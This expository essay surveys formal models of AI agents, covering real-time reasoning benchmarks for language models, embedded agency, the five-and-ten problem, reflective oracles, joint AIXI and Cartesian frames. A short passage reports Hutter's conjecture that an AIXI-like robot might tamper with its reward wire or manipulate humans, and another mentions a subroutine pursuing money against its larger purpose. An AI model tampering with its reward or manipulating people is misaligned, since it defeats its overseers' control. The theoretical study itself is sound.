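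The change still affects learning. Ramstedt and Pal tested Soft Actor-Critic, a leading training method for simulated robots, and found that it did worse when the same tasks ran in real time. Each action takes effect one step later, so the method needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its result. A new method they designed for the delay did better than Soft Actor-Critic whether or not the tasks ran in real time.

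An agent whose calculation takes more than one time step has to divide it into stages. This is a serious restriction for language models, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act.

### Language models in a moving world

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested language models on three games: crossing a road, steering a snake and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, and a model that hasn't answered by then gets a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

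A model that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per game step, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000. A model that kept its answers short was unaffected by the clock, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Two models running in parallel did best under time pressure. One planned without interruption while the other read the unfinished plan and acted on time. Their score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the clock sped up.

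Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, compared three clocks on 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction or booking a cinema seat. The paused clock stops the world while the model calculates, as Dobrev and Hutter assume and as ARC-AGI-3 does. The token clock advances the world by one second for every 64 tokens, so 640 tokens of reasoning delay an action by ten seconds. The wall clock uses the model's actual response time. At high reasoning effort, two of the models completed these shares of the tasks:

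| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | 14% | 24% |

Slow servers explain only part of the drop, since both models also do much worse on the token clock, which ignores server speed. Tang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped all six models they tested on the paused clock, but had mixed effects on the other two clocks.

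Among 12 models tested in real time, the best success rate was 44%. People did better at the games, with 72.0% against 31.7% for the best model, and acted about every 0.87 seconds. On the web tasks, people reached 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra reached 52.2%. The authors suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, so slowness is a problem for people as well as programs.

The ranking of two models can also reverse when the environment doesn't wait for their responses. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of choices in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six kinds of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Both scores are low, and no model in the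 comparison averaged more than 16.62, so speed alone isn't enough.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, also found that giving up some quality for speed can improve results. They report that choosing the right balance raised the win rate in the fighting game Street Fighter by up to 80% and daily returns in a trading test by up to 26.52%.

### Measuring speed and judgment together

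Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, found a way to separate Hutter's two questions while the world is moving. In one of their scenarios, a program must pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. Each decision stays in force until the next one arrives, and the score is the share of time during which the decision in force is correct:

A = O × U + λ.

O is the share of time during which the latest decision isn't out of date, U is the program's accuracy during that time, and λ covers outdated wrong answers that happen to have become right. If the program always answers L seconds late, and the correct decision holds for K separate periods, each longer than L, in a total of T seconds, then

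O = 1 − KL/T.

With 20 periods in 120 seconds and a delay of 3 seconds, O is 0.5. Each period lasts 6 seconds and the delay takes up half of it, so even a program that always chooses correctly would be wrong half the time.

GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, comes close to this case. It was right 99.9% of the time when Lin and Wang ignored delays, but it scored only 49.5% when they counted them. Jev scored 62.4% without delays and 58.5% with them, so most of its errors were errors of judgment. These scores are averages across worlds that update at intervals from half a second to eight seconds, and Astra would do better relative to Jev in slower worlds.

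### Training for a running clock

A model may do badly in real time partly because it has only practised in worlds that pause while it reasons. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on the games Frogger and Snake. When they trained it in games that paused, it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. In Snake, with an update every 50 tokens, it scored 0.02. Training in games that kept running raised this to 0.55. Letting the model see new observations while it was still reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the clock during training raised it to 0.85. On a Snake task outside the training, the final score was 0.60. The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games, but the model learned when to stop reasoning and act.

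Pan and colleagues also used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused or slowed games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1-sol did nothing while the games were running.

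## When the program is part of the world

In both Dobrev's scheme and Hutter's, the world can affect the program only by sending it symbols from O, and the program can affect the world only by emitting symbols from A. This holds even if the world doesn't wait for the program. Hutter also gives each side a work tape that the other can't reach. But real programs run on hardware, which is part of the world. A power cut can stop a program, a fault can alter it and an intruder can read it, and none of these events is an input.

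P2's table has "stay" as its response to "food". If a fault changes this entry to "move", the machine then runs P1. The fault raises the machine's long-run success from 1/3 to 1/2 in the food world, and lowers it from 1 to 1/2 in the world where the food never runs out. The history no longer fits P2's policy, because the machine now moves after "food".

We can still describe this fault within the framing if we treat it as part of the world. From the moment of the fault, P2's outputs have no effect on the world, which behaves as if P2 had moved. The rewards are still correct, much as they are when Dobrev builds other agents into the function World. But the world must then contain a working copy of the altered program.

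A world that can read the program's code is harder to translate into Dobrev's terms. P1 and its slow twin have the same policy, so a world in Dobrev's sense that waits for their outputs cannot treat them differently. A world that can read their code could reward one and withhold reward from the other, so the policy and the world's rule for answering outputs would no longer determine the life.

### A robot with a flat battery

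Hutter considers a robot that learns from rewards. If its hardware wears out gradually, its rewards fall, so it has a reason to maintain itself. But the robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop and get no more rewards, so its first evidence that it should recharge comes too late.

We can add a battery to the food world. It lasts 100 steps, and a third output, "charge", works like "stay" but also refills the battery. Once the battery is empty, the program receives only "blank". P1 gets 50 meals and then nothing. A program that copies P1 but charges at every 50th step gets 49 meals in every 100 steps, forever. Yet nothing in the first 99 steps shows that charging is useful. A program that tries charging early finds only that it wastes a step, so a sensible learner would stop doing it.

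Dobrev's argument that a few fatal errors hardly matter across many test lives helps the tester, but not the owner of a single robot.

Hutter concludes that a robot of this kind needs some built-in abilities, and that these "may not be that rudimentary at all". Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour and an internal reward that depends on the condition of their organs, and human children have years of protection. This is a difficulty for Dobrev's idea of an intellect that knows nothing but can learn, because such an intellect might not survive long enough to learn.

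The reward signal is also open to tampering. The definition makes reward part of the input, so it always arrives exactly as the environment's rule determines, but a physical robot might be able to reach the wire that carries it. Hutter guesses, without proof, that AIXI could tamper with its reward if there were no humans to manipulate instead, but would probably resist where the reward serves its survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs.

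### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and he never has to think about his own brain. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. Emmy is playing real life, and she is inside the environment she is trying to improve.

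For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare the results of different presses and choose the best. Emmy has no such function. Her decision is itself a fact about the environment, and she makes only one, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for a different decision to have been better.

Suppose Emmy is deterministic and copies of her run on two robots that have received the same inputs. In Dobrev's scheme, each robot is part of the other's world, so a planner would hold the other robot's output fixed while varying its own, even though the two outputs can't differ. Whether Emmy controls one robot or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

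Emmy is also smaller than her environment. Suppose her memory has 20 bits and everything else has 30. The whole world has 2⁵⁰ possible states and her memory has 2²⁰, so on average each state of her memory has to stand for about a billion states of the world. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about her world, whereas the usual kind of Bayesian reasoning starts with many and rules them out one by one. But the counting argument only excludes a full record of the world's state. It doesn't exclude a short, correct rule for how the state changes, although even with that rule she would lack the memory to calculate exactly what happens next.

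Finally, Emmy is made of parts that she can change. She might improve herself, or damage her own goals by mistake. She might also start a subroutine to earn money for some larger purpose, and the subroutine might pursue money at that purpose's expense. The three assumptions don't cover any of this because they describe the program as a single fixed thing.

### Five dollars or ten

Knowing its own program can make an agent's choice harder. In the five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant's main example, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes.

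The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives one amount and taking the $10 gives a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe because there seems to be no such proof, but a proof of the following statement S would qualify: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

- Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it, if it searches for long enough, and takes the $5.
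- The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5.
- The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
- So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, turns this into a real proof. It states that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, because taking the $5 makes S true.

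Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To estimate the result of taking the $10, they divide by the probability that they will take it, which is zero if they are certain they won't. Being slightly uncertain avoids the division by zero, but the estimates can still be bad. For example, suppose an agent is confident that it always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then looks dangerous to it, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too.

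An agent can sometimes avoid the five-and-ten problem by occasionally taking each action at random, so that it learns what really follows. Treating the program as separate from its environment avoids the problem altogether. Dobrev's World(s, a) has a value for every output a, including those the program will never emit, so a planner can compare them. The five-and-ten problem shows how much an ordinary calculation of the best move depends on this separation. It doesn't show that practical programs often make this mistake, since few of them search for proofs about their own source code.

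### Letting the world compute the program

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a definition of intelligence without the boundary between agent and environment. In the first of two stages, they put the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can read and change them, but left the calculation to an outside machine that returns its result at once. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets.

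If environments can recognise an agent's code, no agent can be the best in every environment in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for its code. It always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

They then removed the outside machine. The environment now computes the agent, in the same way as it computes everything else. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a history is

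V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = the sum, over every πₜ, of ρ(πₜ given π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ gives the probability of what the world does next, u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula contains no outputs or inputs. The best agent is the highest-value initial program π₁ of at most l bits.

Suppose the fault occurs in P2 early on with probability 1/2. In the world where the food never runs out, P2's expected success is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so P2 is still a better program to start with than P1. We are now rating a starting text together with whatever the world may do to it, rather than a policy.

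Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and one pattern in it is its "heart". The score is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy it, so a good initial square has to avoid or withstand them. If l is 100, the square is 10 cells wide and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible squares, about 10³⁰.

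After the first step, nothing distinguishes the agent from the rest of the grid. Its cells may spread, and the heart may drift from where it started. Orseau and Ring accept this, and think it an advantage that their framework lets people ask where an agent ends or what it means for one to die. They also accept that the agent makes no real choices, since the world computes everything it does. Only the programmers who write the initial program choose, and they are part of the world too.

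The definition makes few assumptions that could be false, but it also gives a designer little to work with. Orseau and Ring admit that it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about and that we know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suspect that it captures all the problems of embedded agents but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

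### Why AIXI's worlds leave out its equals

AIXI has a more specific difficulty with worlds that contain agents like itself, because no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable world.

Suppose a program T could do this. At each step, T would use the history so far to calculate a probability for each possible next symbol. We could build a world that runs its own copy of T on the same history and sends whichever of "blank" and "food" T gives the lower probability. This world is computable because T is. Yet T gives each symbol that arrives a probability of at most 1/2, however long it has been learning.

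AIXI avoids this trap by being uncomputable, which makes it more powerful than any world it considers. But if the world contains a second AIXI, the world is uncomputable too, and the first AIXI gives it no weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that proofs about AIXI that assume the true environment is among its hypotheses then don't apply. The same problem arises if we treat damage to AIXI as part of the world, because the world then has to contain a damaged copy of AIXI.

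Game theorists met this difficulty earlier as the grain of truth problem. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other agents will do. The problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who expect the others to use policies from that set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect in every round. A player scores higher in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The example is the set of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. An agent that expects its opponent to follow one of these policies does best by following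 one itself, so the set is closed. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the set. Until 2016, researchers knew of only small closed sets like this one.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. A program can ask the oracle whether a program T, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p, and no if it is less than p and T always gives an output. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

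Allowing the oracle to answer at random avoids the obvious paradox, in which T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is greater than 1/2, then 1 − q is less than 1/2, so the oracle should always answer no, which would make q equal to 0. If q is less than 1/2, the oracle should always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore q = 1/2.

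No program can calculate such an oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approach the answers of at least one such oracle. At stage k, the program has approximate answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It checks them by running the programs the questions are about for k steps, and if it finds a contradiction, it goes back and tries other answers. Every answer eventually settles close to its final value, but nobody can tell when.

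An agent with access to the oracle can use it to choose an action. Suppose "move" has an expected value of 0.6 and "stay" has 0.5. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 has a better than even chance of outputting 1. The oracle answers yes, so the agent moves. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are equally good. The agent can be built from a program and the oracle, so it belongs to the same class as the worlds it considers. That class includes every computable policy as well as its own ideal agents, so this solves the problem for a far larger set than the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

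Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. In matching pennies, player 1 wins when the two coins show the same side, and player 2 wins when they differ. Leike and colleagues construct a case in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, but either player could win every round by changing its moves while the other kept to its routine. Neither changes, because neither knows that the game is matching pennies, and each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine will end its rewards for good.

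Agents can overcome such beliefs through Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks one possible world at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. If all the agents do this, for any small margin the probability that each is within that margin of its best response tends to 1. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to the original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players who know the game they are repeating. They supply one and extend the method to alphabets with more than two symbols. Leike and Taylor were co-authors on both papers.

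Reflective oracles answer the objection that AIXI can't model agents as powerful as itself, but they do much less to solve Emmy's other problems. The agents still have unlimited time and memory, which Wyeth and Hutter call the main limitation of this approach. The oracle is also outside the world, so a fault or flat battery can't affect it.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI predicts its inputs from its outputs but doesn't predict its outputs. The most direct way to make it treat itself as part of the world is to use one predictor for the whole history of outputs and inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, and Wyeth and Hutter investigated whether it does.

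Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses, one of which gave "move" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. After it moves, and before any input arrives, it assigns the first hypothesis nine times the probability of the second. Ordinary AIXI would not change these probabilities until the input arrived.

Wyeth and Hutter prove their main negative result in a very simple world with two possible outputs and two possible inputs, where each input copies the output just before it. They show that for some infinite sequences of outputs, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct input falls below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of inputs shrinks towards zero.

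Ordinary AIXI's predictor can't fail like this. If the copying world has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the predictor always gives the whole sequence of inputs a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. Each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the sequence's probability falls by at least half, so this can happen at most twenty times.

Rescaling the joint predictor's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 removes the failure in this world. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs in the predictor stop producing symbols. If the probabilities of the two possible next symbols are 0.6 and 0.1, for example, dividing each by their sum gives about 0.86 and 0.14. With this correction, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic world that keeps sending inputs, whatever outputs the agent emits. Whether it also learns worlds that involve chance is an open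 problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

The negative result applies only when an adversary chooses the outputs to mislead the predictor, and no program can generate such a sequence. Joint AIXI chooses its own outputs and may never produce such a sequence. So Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the usual guarantees for AIXI don't extend to joint AIXI, but they haven't shown that joint AIXI behaves badly in any reasonable world.

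### Where to draw the boundary

We can use the boundary without believing that it is physically real. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference that the observer chooses. The frame determines what belongs to the agent and what counts as originating an action, having a goal or adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that temperature as its goal, unless we adopt a principle that excludes such trivial goals.

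Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between agent and world with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick seems to belong to a person who is using it to feel the way, but not to someone who is examining it. Similarly, in a learning program with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network together with its source of random numbers, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones counted as part of the world. The best policy can differ between the two. Whether a benchmark harness belongs to the program is the same kind of question. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

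Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, supply some of the mathematics. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that gives the outcome for each pair. We can write it as a table. Suppose that P1 or P2 runs in the world where the food never runs out, and that the fault always strikes P2 early unless its memory is shielded:

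| | Shielded memory | Unshielded memory |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P2 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the agent is only the program, it chooses a row and the environment determines the column, so no option guarantees a success above 1/2. If the memory is also part of the agent, it can choose any cell, and P2 with shielded memory guarantees a success of 1. The two frames describe the same physical facts but differ in what the agent can achieve.

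Garrabrant and colleagues also define relations between frames, so the program here can be a subagent of the larger agent, as a sales department is of a company. Two options that always lead to the same outcomes count as one, just as P1 and its slow twin have the same policy. Exchanging rows and columns swaps the agent and the environment. The theory lets us move the boundary between the agent and its environment, but within each frame the two are still separate and the agent is free to choose any row.

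This is a good defence of the framing as a tool. Noughts and crosses has a natural boundary because nothing that happens on the board can alter the computer. If a robot has to manage its own battery, we can count the battery as part of the world and add a gauge to the inputs, so the robot at least gets a warning. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though one candidate is to choose the frame that predicts best.

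A frame can also be factually wrong, because it includes a claim about where the outputs go. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had connected its models to real organisations, so the testers were wrong about the environment.
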